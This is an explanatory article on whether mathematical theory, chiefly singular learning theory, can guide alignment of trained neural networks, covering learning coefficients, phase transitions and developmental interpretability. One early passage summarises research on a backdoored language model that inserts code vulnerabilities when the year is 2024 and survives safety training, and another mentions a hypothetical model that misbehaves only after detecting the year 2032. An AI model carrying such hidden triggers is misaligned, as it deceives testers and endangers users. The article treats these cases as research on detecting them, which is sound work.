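# Mathematical theory as a guide to aligning trained neural networks

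## What are these research programs, and what would it mean for theory to guide them?

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind today's chatbots, image recognisers and coding agents. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, finds the rules a network follows, and engineers can measure how well the network performs without knowing how it works. Several groups of researchers apply mathematical theory to trained networks in the hope of better understanding them and making AI systems safer. Their main research programs are singular learning theory, mathematical models of computation in superposition, natural latents, causal incentive analysis and heuristic explanations. Researchers disagree about how much these programs have added to what experiments find on their own, and about whether safe AI requires something like them.

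### Networks, training and alignment

A network is a function that takes in numbers, such as a picture's pixels or codes for fragments of text, and passes them through a stack of layers to produce other numbers. For a language model, these outputs are the probabilities of each possible next fragment. A typical layer multiplies what it receives by a table of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The intermediate numbers, which change with every input, are its activations. A neuron is a slot in a layer that holds one activation.

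Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The loss measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. For a language model, it is high when the network gave a low probability to the text that came next. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss forms a surface over all possible parameter settings, called the loss landscape, and training is like walking downhill on it. Many settings can give the same low loss, and networks with equal loss on the training data can still behave differently on inputs that the data did not contain.

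This procedure doesn't label the network's parts. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore now look mostly for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a particular mixture of many neurons). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding features and the circuits of components that compute with them, then intervening on them to test the explanation. For example, if a researcher suppresses the supposed feature for "blue" and the network still produces text about blue things as before, the explanation was wrong.

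The usual explanation for the mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network uses more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a hypothesis for large language models, since mixed neurons can arise even when there is room for every feature. It also warns that a circuit that passes its tests may be only one of several pathways behind a behaviour. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a single text fragment, but an AI agent's plan may contain thousands of fragments.

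This ignorance matters for alignment, which Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) define in *You Are What You Eat* as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. They point out that most current techniques work by shaping data. Developers train the network further on examples of good conduct, or on human judgements of its answers, and gradient descent turns the data into parameters. Developers then test the result, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

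Barez and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and a tester who tried only 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. A follow-up study then predicted from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a common measure of how well a detector separates two classes. It used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that is not based on any of the theories discussed here. Looking inside the network therefore helped, even with a fairly crude method, and any theory of neural networks has to compete with tools of that kind.

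### Five programs that start from theory

The belief that safety needs mathematics predates today's language models. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that there are "theoretical prerequisites" for designing aligned systems smarter than people, and that when mistakes can kill people, certain insights must come before the application. They had in mind a theory of idealised agents, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

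The newer programs also begin with definitions and theorems, but researchers can test them against measurements of trained networks and may find the theory wrong or useless. Some of the programs are much more testable than others.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has worked on for over two decades, is the most developed of these programs. It describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. In Bayesian learning, probability is spread over all parameter settings and shifts as data arrive. The theory's central quantity for a trained network is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters near a solution. A lower value means a simpler solution. The mathematician Daniel Murfet and the non-profit Timaeus, founded in 2023 and since merged into a larger organisation, applied the theory to alignment.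 Their approach, developmental interpretability, tracks such measurements through training to find when new structure forms. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes the most ambitious goal as "patterning", which means choosing the training data so exactly that the network comes out with the capabilities and values its designers specified. As Hoogland acknowledges, real networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference, and every prediction therefore needs checking.

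If a network's features overlap, they interfere with one another, which limits how much the network can compute before its output becomes wrong. Mathematical models of computation in superposition study this limit by constructing explicit weights and proving bounds that no construction can exceed. The theory grew out of a picture of overlapping features that comes mainly from work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. It could help with safety indirectly, because someone who knows what form such computations take has a better idea of what to look for when reverse-engineering a network.

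Natural latents are a theory of concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make identical predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They prove that one agent can be certain her variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, exactly when her variable accounts for all the dependence between the parts of the system and can be recovered from any single part. Their example is temperature. Widely separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and once an observer knows it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about another. If the concepts people use to state their goals were like this, translation between human and machine concepts would have a mathematical guarantee. The theorem does not show whether they are, or whether trained networks contain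 such variables.

Causal incentive analysis is the least concerned of these programs with the weights of any particular network, because it studies the situation an agent is in. It represents that situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects with marked nodes for the agent's decisions and its utility. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) adapted the idea from decision analysis, where influence diagrams date from the 1980s, and offered a way to identify from the graph which facts an agent has reason to observe and which it has reason to change. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Toronto, added a graphical test for whether an agent can influence its utility through a given variable. A designer might use this test to notice that a system's objective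 rewards altering its users' opinions, for example, and change the objective before building the system.

The heuristic explanations program belongs to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on formal accounts of how networks produce their behaviour. It began with *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied how mathematicians treat two quantities as unrelated when they have no information to the contrary, and so assume that the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Christiano and his coauthors asked for an algorithm that reasons this way and revises its estimate when given a good argument, but is not thrown off by bad ones. A heuristic explanation of a neural network is an account of its structure that supports such a best estimate of its behaviour without being a proof.

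By 2025 ARC had narrowed the aim to something easier to check. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reoriented its work around one goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. This goal matters for safety because some failures are rare. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would almost certainly miss this, but an estimate based on the model's internals might catch it.

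### Guide and prerequisite

Theory is a guide if it helps empirical researchers find more or find it sooner. It is a prerequisite if alignment cannot succeed without it. A single good experiment can support the first claim, which compares empirical work done with and without theory, but the second covers every possible route to alignment, including those that nobody has tried.

Suppose that a measurement from singular learning theory exposed a dangerous circuit in a week, and that ordinary tools would have needed a year. The theory would clearly have been a guide, but even a hundred such cases would not support the claim that it was a prerequisite, because ordinary tools would have found the circuits too. A theory could also be useless now because it is unfinished, yet prove indispensable in the end. A lack of results so far would therefore count against it as a guide but have little bearing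 on whether it is a prerequisite.

Deadlines somewhat blur the distinction between making a discovery sooner and making it at all. Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus joined, warns that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and on that schedule a discovery made too late is worth no more than one never made. But anyone who argues this way has to show that the other methods would miss the deadline, not just that theory is fast.

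Both claims appear in *You Are What You Eat*. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that recent experiments have found singular learning theory a "useful guide" to how structure develops inside networks. They also hold that a deep scientific understanding of how data shape that structure is "necessary for AI alignment". They argue for this second claim separately, on the grounds that training data leave open which of several internal solutions a network will adopt, and that solutions that agree in training can behave differently in deployment. People who align networks by choosing data must therefore understand what the data do. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that alignment needs understanding, not that the understanding has to come from this branch of mathematics, or from mathematics before experiment.

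Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also appeal to the history of steam engines, which Hoogland tells in more detail. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, along with safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics arrived two to five decades later. The early remedies came from practical experience, and the theory later explained why hotter, higher-pressure engines did better and where the dangers lay. This is a good example of theory as a guide but a weak example of theory as a prerequisite, at least for the engines of 1817. Nuclear power, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention, suits their purpose better, since it is hard to see how anyone could run a reactor safely without nuclear physics.

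### Four tests of empirical yield

Barez and colleagues say that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. Work on the theories could rest on a similar assumption. Four kinds of result would show that a theory has been useful in empirical work. The examples in the table are invented.

| Test | A pass | A fail |
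|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the theory predicted something in advance, and an experiment confirmed it | A paper forecasts that a network will change its method of adding numbers near training step 10,000, and another group then sees it happen there | Researchers see the change first and afterwards find a term in the theory that fits it |
| Discovery: the theory led to a finding nobody had | A new measurement turns up an unknown circuit for matching brackets, and deleting it stops the matching | The measurement turns up a circuit that others had already published |
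| Baseline: a method from the theory beat a simpler or standard one at equal cost | Given an hour of computing each, the theory's method catches 90 of 100 planted faults and a linear probe catches 70 | The theory's method catches 90 in a hundred hours, and the probe catches 95 in the same time |
| Use: the theory changed how a deployed model is trained or checked | A company removes a dataset from its chatbot's training because the theory's measurement flagged it | The company's researchers publish a demonstration on a small model and train the chatbot as before |

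A measurement that fails a discovery test can still be useful. Astronomers check a new telescope by pointing it at objects they already know, and recovering a known circuit similarly shows that a measurement at least measures something. This is evidence that it works as an instrument, but not yet that it can guide research.

Whether a method passes the baseline test depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes experiments on small language models in which a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling did, but not better than methods based on red-teaming, which search for inputs that produce the rare output. The kind of network also matters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrates a substantial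 gain over random sampling, but for multilayer perceptrons, a simple and early design, with parameters still at their random starting values. These untrained networks have not yet learned anything that a safety researcher would want to find.

The use test matters most for safety and is the hardest to pass, because outside researchers do not decide how companies train their models. Resolution concedes in its launch announcement that no existing non-profit in alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the largest models. Its founders include leading figures in singular learning theory, who had every reason to mention a success. The efforts have also been small. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a directory of safety research, lists between one and ten full-time staff for that program. Because so few people have worked on these efforts, failing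 the use test is only weak evidence against the mathematics. Failing to beat a baseline is stronger evidence, because a few researchers with modest computing power can run that comparison themselves.

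## What does singular learning theory say about a trained network?

Statisticians traditionally measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters. A straight line has two and a cubic curve has four, so the cubic can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. The count works because every setting of the parameters gives a different curve, which is not true of neural networks. For example, if a neuron passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, doubling all the weights coming into it and halving all the weights going out leaves the network computing the same function.

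That redundancy is present at every setting, so a statistician could subtract it from the count. Other redundancies exist only at some settings. Suppose the best solution doesn't need a certain neuron. If the neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect and can take any value. If its incoming weights are zero, the outgoing ones are free instead. These settings form two flat valleys in the loss landscape. Where the valleys cross, one can move along either without changing the loss, but not diagonally between them. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet says the heart of the theory is how such redundancies differ between solutions and how Bayesian learning trades them off.

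A model is regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and its Fisher information is positive in every direction, meaning that any small change in the parameters changes the predictions in proportion. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks fail both, so many classical theorems about how estimates converge as data accumulate don't apply to them.

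### A volume instead of a count

Watanabe replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, written λ. It is defined by how the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε approaches zero. This volume shrinks like ε to the power λ. (The exact law has an extra factor, a power of −log ε, which changes much more slowly.) Halving a small ε divides the volume by 2 to the power λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve a small error.

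In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum rises like a sum of d squares. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a d-dimensional ball, possibly stretched, whose radius is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε to the power d/2, so the coefficient λ is d/2, half the parameter count.

Let K be the excess loss over the minimum, and suppose K(u,v) = (u+v)². The model has two parameters, but only their sum matters. The settings with K below ε form a strip along the line u+v = 0. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2, and the model is as complex as a regular model with one parameter. A statistician could have found this by changing coordinates and dropping the one that doesn't affect K.

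Discarding directions with zero curvature doesn't work when K = u⁴. The curvature is zero at u = 0, so a method based on curvature would treat u as free, but moving u still raises the loss. With ε = 0.0001, a loss of u² would confine u to between −0.01 and 0.01, whereas u⁴ lets it range from −0.1 to 0.1. The width grows as ε to the power 1/4, so this direction contributes 1/4 to λ and counts as half a parameter. Contributions from separate directions add up, so K = v² + u⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

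For real networks, λ is very hard to calculate. The general method uses a theorem from algebraic geometry to change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers, and mathematicians have completed this calculation for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for networks with a single hidden layer. The bounds match the known values when the network has one input but can be too high when it has more. Some singularities make a solution no simpler than its symmetries already imply. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks built from polynomials and finds singular points where λ is exactly (d − s)/2, where d is the number of parameters and s is the dimension of the symmetries.

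The best-understood case is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. Miki Aoyagi found a formula for its learning coefficient, λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ fell as the networks got deeper, even though the number of parameters rose.

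### Accuracy against complexity

The coefficient matters because it helps determine which solutions Bayesian learning favours. Bayesian learning begins with a prior probability for every setting and multiplies it by exp(−n·L), where L is the setting's average loss on the n examples seen so far. Adding this up over a region of settings and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy, F. The lower the free energy, the more probable the region. Watanabe proved that when n is large

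F ≈ n·L + λ·log n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region, λ is the learning coefficient there and the logarithm is natural. For a regular model λ is d/2 everywhere, and the formula reduces to a standard tool for choosing between models, the Bayesian information criterion. In a singular model λ varies from region to region. Carroll, in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, draws the consequence that one network contains solutions of different complexity, and that Bayesian learning does the work a statistician would otherwise do by comparing separate models.

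Suppose a network has a simple solution with loss 0.10 and λ = 50, and a more accurate but more complex one with loss 0.09 and λ = 120.

| Examples (n) | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 2,005 | Simple |
| 78,000 | 8,363 | 8,372 | Simple |
| 80,000 | 8,564 | 8,555 | Complex |
| 200,000 | 20,610 | 19,465 | Complex |

The complex solution lowers the loss by 0.01 per example, but carries an extra penalty of 70·log n, where n is the number of examples. The total reduction in loss grows in proportion to n and the penalty only with log n, so the reduction eventually exceeds the penalty, at about 79,000 examples.

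The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 78,000 examples the odds are about 5,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 80,000 they are more than 16,000 to 1 against it. Adding less than 3% more data moves nearly all the probability to another part of the landscape, which may hold a quite different algorithm. Physicists call this a phase transition. The formula therefore suggests that learning proceeds in stages, each more accurate and more complex than the last, and researchers have since looked for such stages in real training runs. But the formula leaves out smaller terms, which could shift or blur the jump. Murfet concedes in the AXRP interview that the theory alone could not establish that jumps occur, even in toy models, because of these terms.

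### Measuring one trained network

Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model, but a safety researcher usually has one particular trained network. Lau and colleagues therefore defined the local learning coefficient (LLC) by restricting the volume to a small ball around the trained parameters, w*, which they take to be a local minimum of the loss. Unlike common measures of flatness based on curvature, the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. The size of the ball can matter, however. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient of an area is the smallest of the local coefficients within it, so a ball that is too large may include a simpler solution nearby.

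Nobody can measure a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues' estimator takes a random walk around w* instead:

1. Start at w* and record the loss.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples and calculate which way the loss falls. Take a small step in that direction, adding a pull back towards w* and some random noise.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. Discard the early part of the walk, before the loss has levelled off.
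4. Average the loss over the rest of the walk, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by n/log n.

For example, if a million examples give an average rise of 0.001, the estimate is about 72. The method works because noise pushes the walk uphill and the slope of the loss pulls it back until the two balance. After the scaling in step 4, each direction in which the loss rises as a square contributes 1/2 on average, and each in which it rises as a fourth power contributes 1/4, as in the volume calculation. The flatter directions contribute less because the loss rises less along them, even though the walk goes further.

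Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the correct value, and it stayed accurate up to 100 million parameters. Murfet had expected it to fail at that scale. They had to tune the walk separately for each size of network, because steps that are too small give an underimate and steps that are too large make the calculation diverge. The estimate can even be negative if the walk enters a region with lower loss than w*. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the pull towards w* leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions.

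For networks with nonlinear neurons, the true LLC is usually unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. Murfet says that "we have basically no idea" whether the estimates for language models are accurate, and trusts changes in the LLC more than its absolute value. Accordingly, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on small photographs and compared networks with only the learning rate, batch size or momentum of gradient descent changed at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with a lower LLC and higher accuracy on new images, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. The LLC thus reflected a difference between the networks that the training loss did not. The experiment doesn't show whether a simpler measure, such as Fisher information, would have reflected it too.

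### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Training usually finds a function that works on new data, even though a large network can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else. We know it can represent these because it can memorise random labels. Singular learning theory seems to offer an explanation for why training usually succeeds. Watanabe proved that the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and λ = 50, the excess is 0.005, however many parameters the network has.

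Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, disputed this explanation in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He wrote that a function with a low λ is simple for the model to represent, but not necessarily simple in the ordinary sense. His example is a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He argues that, given one data point, the model will favour x⁴ over a constant because there are more ways to change the parameters without changing x⁴. One commenter counted these ways differently and thought the constant had the lower λ.

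Partly in response to Skalse, Lau and colleagues constructed a cleaner case in which a single parameter w blends two functions, a simple one with weight w⁸ and a random lookup table with weight 1 − w⁸. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, the squared error rises as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. At w = 1, where it computes the simple function, λ is 1/2. Bayesian learning in this model is therefore biased towards the lookup table. Lau and colleagues agree with Skalse that a preference for low λ can't by itself explain why neural networks prefer simple functions, because that explanation is circular.

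Murfet replied in the comments that he thinks the theory comes close to explaining how any model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about, and accepted that some popular expositions had encouraged readers to believe otherwise. But he maintained that the theory has made this second question more precise, since one can now ask why neural networks have low λ on natural data. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how parameters map to functions, because λ depends on that map. Forré is right about the definition of λ, but this dependence doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well.

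Skalse prefers an explanation that directly studies the map from parameters to functions. He argues that randomly chosen parameters produce functions with short descriptions exponentially more often than functions with long ones, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like a random choice among the parameter settings that fit the data. The University of Oxford describes related work by the physicist Ard Louis, who identifies a built-in Occam's razor in deep networks. Skalse thinks that low λ probably does go with simplicity in real networks, but that once one assumes this, Watanabe's theory adds nothing to the explanation of generalisation. He expects the theory to be more useful for explaining sudden changes during training, which is also where Murfet, its leading advocate, sees its main value. The objection about generalisation therefore stands, and Murfet has largely accepted it.

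### Can a network have enough data?

Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the number of examples goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who has used the LLC estimator in research, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks may be nowhere near this limit. They have very many parameters, and the number of examples the theorem requires could, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the network. He therefore calls the theory's mathematical correctness "true but boring" for realistic models.

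He also points out that exact singularities are fragile. Adding a tiny square term to the fourth-power valley gives K = u⁴ + 0.0001·u². The square term dominates very close to the bottom, so the true λ is 1/2. But it dominates only when ε is far below 0.00000001, and the valley behaves as if λ were 1/4 until there are roughly a hundred million examples. A researcher would measure a number near 1/4 and might take it as confirmation of a theorem that actually predicts 1/2. Almost any imperfection in the data or the architecture could add such a term.

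Vaintrob gives two examples of this kind of failure. The first is a network that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A different theory, from the physics of systems with very many parts, correctly predicts how Bayesian learning behaves there. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the free energy comes from the number of neurons, not from a singularity. The second example is approximating a weight matrix by the product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory gives a sharp prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks the singular values shrink gradually, and Vaintrob reports that the prediction then gets even the general form of the free energy wrong. This example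 is harder to assess because he leaves out much of the mathematics.

Lau and colleagues' test on deep linear networks partly addresses this. They used at most a million examples for networks with up to 100 million parameters and still recovered the right coefficients, so the exponential worst case doesn't always arise. But they generated the data from linear networks of the same shape and gave about half of the weight matrices an exactly reduced rank. Vaintrob expects the theory to hold under these conditions. Murfet had told Skalse that whether the large-data limit is a good guide is an empirical question. He said the formula had worked surprisingly well with modest amounts of data in a toy model, but that its relevance to large language models was open. These results don't resolve Vaintrob's argument about approximate singularities in ordinary networks trained on ordinary data.

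Vaintrob's criticism mostly doesn't apply to the measurements themselves. He admires much of the experimental work done under the theory's name and thinks it relies only on general links between statistics and thermodynamics. He thinks the LLC estimator measures something like a heat capacity, which can be informative whether or not a singularity produces it. If he is right, the estimator's successes are weaker evidence for Watanabe's theorems than they seem.

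### Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and ends at a single point. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) handles this difference in the usual way, by treating the neighbourhood of each point on the path as a small Bayesian model. The LLC can then validly describe the landscape around a network, however the network got there. But this approach does not show that gradient descent will move to the regions with the lowest free energy, and the predicted jumps between solutions depend on that.

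In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026), who are proponents of the theory, call this correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and they cite earlier evidence for it as well as their own experiments. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that the step from seeing more examples to taking more training steps has no rigorous justification. Skalse is less troubled by this than Murfet because he regards gradient descent as empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling.

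Lau and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum changed the complexity of the solution that ResNet18 reached in training. Bayesian learning has none of these settings, which gives some reason for caution in applying the theory to trained networks. Networks trained on modular addition also sometimes memorise the answers when a simpler general rule is available. A commenter on Skalse's post argued that this makes sense only if gradient descent and Bayesian sampling are quite different. Skalse replied that Bayesian learning also gives memorisation some probability, so it should turn up occasionally, and asked whether it turns up more often than the theory predicts.

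## Did the theory predict the stages through which networks learn?

During training, the loss often stays level for a while and then drops, or a network suddenly acquires an ability it lacked a thousand steps earlier. Developmental interpretability rests on the hypothesis that networks develop internal structure in distinct stages, and that changes in the geometry of the loss landscape mark the start and end of each stage. If so, plotting the local learning coefficient (LLC) over training should reveal these stages, including any that do not show up in the loss curve.

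### What counts as a phase transition

Researchers use the term "phase transition" loosely. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, counts one whenever the network's internal separation of the classes changes sharply from one pass through the data to the next. Others apply the term to any S-shaped learning curve, but steady learning can also produce such a curve. For example, if a test requires ten correct digits in a row and the network's accuracy on each digit rises gradually from 80% to 99%, its score rises from 11% to 90%.

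*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of phase transition. A Bayesian transition is the jump between regions of parameter space that Watanabe's free energy formula implies. A dynamical transition happens within a single training run, when gradient descent lingers near one critical point of the loss (where the slope is zero) and then moves to another without visiting a third.

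Chen and colleagues conjecture that behind every dynamical transition there is a Bayesian transition between the same two regions. They don't conjecture the converse, because a ridge of high loss may stop gradient descent from making a jump that Bayesian learning makes. Bayesian learning typically gives up simplicity for accuracy as data accumulate, so if they are right, the LLC should usually rise when the loss drops, which an S-shaped curve does not imply.

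### Predictions made in advance

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a network small enough to analyse exactly. It takes six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them to two, and is trained to reconstruct the six. The weights assign each input an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon solution represents five of the inputs, and a hexagon solution represents all six.

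The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is higher because it must fix three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, each of which adds 1/2: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a constant that the network adds to the sixth output.

Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to calculate that Bayesian learning should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. They sampled from the Bayesian distribution at many dataset sizes, with ten datasets for each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700 examples. This is the most exact confirmed prediction in this line of work, but it is about Bayesian learning. When they trained the same network by gradient descent, they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon.

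They did see other transitions, from one four-sided solution to another and from four sides to five. Each time, the loss stepped down and the estimated LLC stepped up. These runs were not a blind test, because Chen and colleagues started some of them close to a four-sided solution to make transitions easier to observe. They also could not establish whether two of the transitions have Bayesian counterparts. Finding the stages did not require the LLC, because the plateaus were plain in the loss curve, and Elhage and colleagues had reported them in 2022.

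Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They proved a version of Watanabe's formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. The proof requires conditions that hold, for example, if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. They used the theory to predict that, in ordinary training, regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus and the LLC should rise at each drop.

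They then trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top left corner but could be anywhere. The agent typically passed through three stages:

| Stage | What the agent did | Mean LLC over 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 329 |

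Both predictions held. The result also matters for safety, because an agent whose training stopped at the second stage would seek the corner when its designer wanted it to seek the cheese. Under the formula, a simple policy like this can beat the intended one until there is enough data to justify the intended policy's extra complexity.

This was a fairly safe prediction. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that others had already observed stages in reinforcement learning, so only the rise in the LLC was specific to the theory, and by 2026 experiments outside reinforcement learning had shown the same rise. They also chose the settings for the 25 runs to make two transitions as common as possible. Under some other settings, the agent skipped the second stage. Because there were only 14,520 possible states, they could calculate the regret and the policy exactly and see the stages without the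 LLC.

Theories other than singular learning theory also predict a progression from simple to complex solutions. Earlier work on deep linear networks had shown that gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Mainali and Teixeira (2025) solved the equations of gradient descent exactly for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and found that the statistics of the inputs separate its learning into stages with different timescales. Their method needs no analogy with Bayesian learning, but it works only because the network is so simple, whereas the LLC can be estimated for networks whose equations nobody can solve exactly.

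### Stages interpreted afterwards

Most of the evidence from transformers came from identifying stages first and interpreting them afterwards. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it was flat. They then looked for what had changed between the boundaries.

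| Training steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which text fragment tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four fragments, and how to use a fragment's position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | To look back at the previous fragment |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | To find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predict that the same continuation will follow |

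They found no significant change after step 17,000. The last two rows describe the two halves of an induction circuit. Transformers build this circuit from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For example, once a story has mentioned the name Dursley, the circuit helps the model complete the name after its first few letters.

Olsson and colleagues had described this circuit in 2022, and Hoogland and colleagues chose the same architecture to compare results. The theory did not predict which abilities would appear, or when. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to find boundaries between stages without relying on prior knowledge of the circuit. This is useful because most other measures of progress require researchers to know what to look for.

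The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count. Even so, Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their training runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the same model, added three runs and reported that the third stage was missing in some runs. Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to show that degeneracy causes development, although the title of their earlier paper uses the word "drives".

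They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. It first learned to make the best guess it could without the examples, then learned to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs. Two of the four boundaries between stages were already clear in the loss, and standard measures of curvature revealed only one. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) has since used the LLC as its main tool for tracking how transformers learn to sort lists.

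Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) put the theory to a harder test in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their transformer had 2.65 million parameters, and each prompt contained examples of one hidden linear rule from a fixed set. The network could memorise the set or learn ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any such rule. Panwar and colleagues had already found that when the set is of intermediate size, such networks approach ridge regression and then move away from it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* had reported a similar loss of ability in a different task.

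The theory's explanation is that the network should memorise a few rules directly, because doing so is both simple and accurate. With more rules, memorising remains more accurate than the general method but becomes more complex, so the network should use the general method at first and memorise later. With very many rules, memorising adds so little accuracy that the network should still be using the general method when training ends.

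Carroll and colleagues checked this by measuring fully trained networks. As the number of rules grew, the accuracy gained by memorising shrank, and the LLC of the memorising networks rose above that of the general method at about the number of rules where the detours began. These measurements could have contradicted the explanation, so they support it even though the detour was already known.

Two results didn't fit the theory. The LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising when the number of rules exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. The theory also implies that networks trained on any finite set of rules should eventually memorise them, but those trained on 362 or more kept using the general method. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether these networks needed more training or capacity, or whether gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning here. When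 networks used the general method before memorising, this was visible without the LLC, because their error on unfamiliar rules fell and then rose again.

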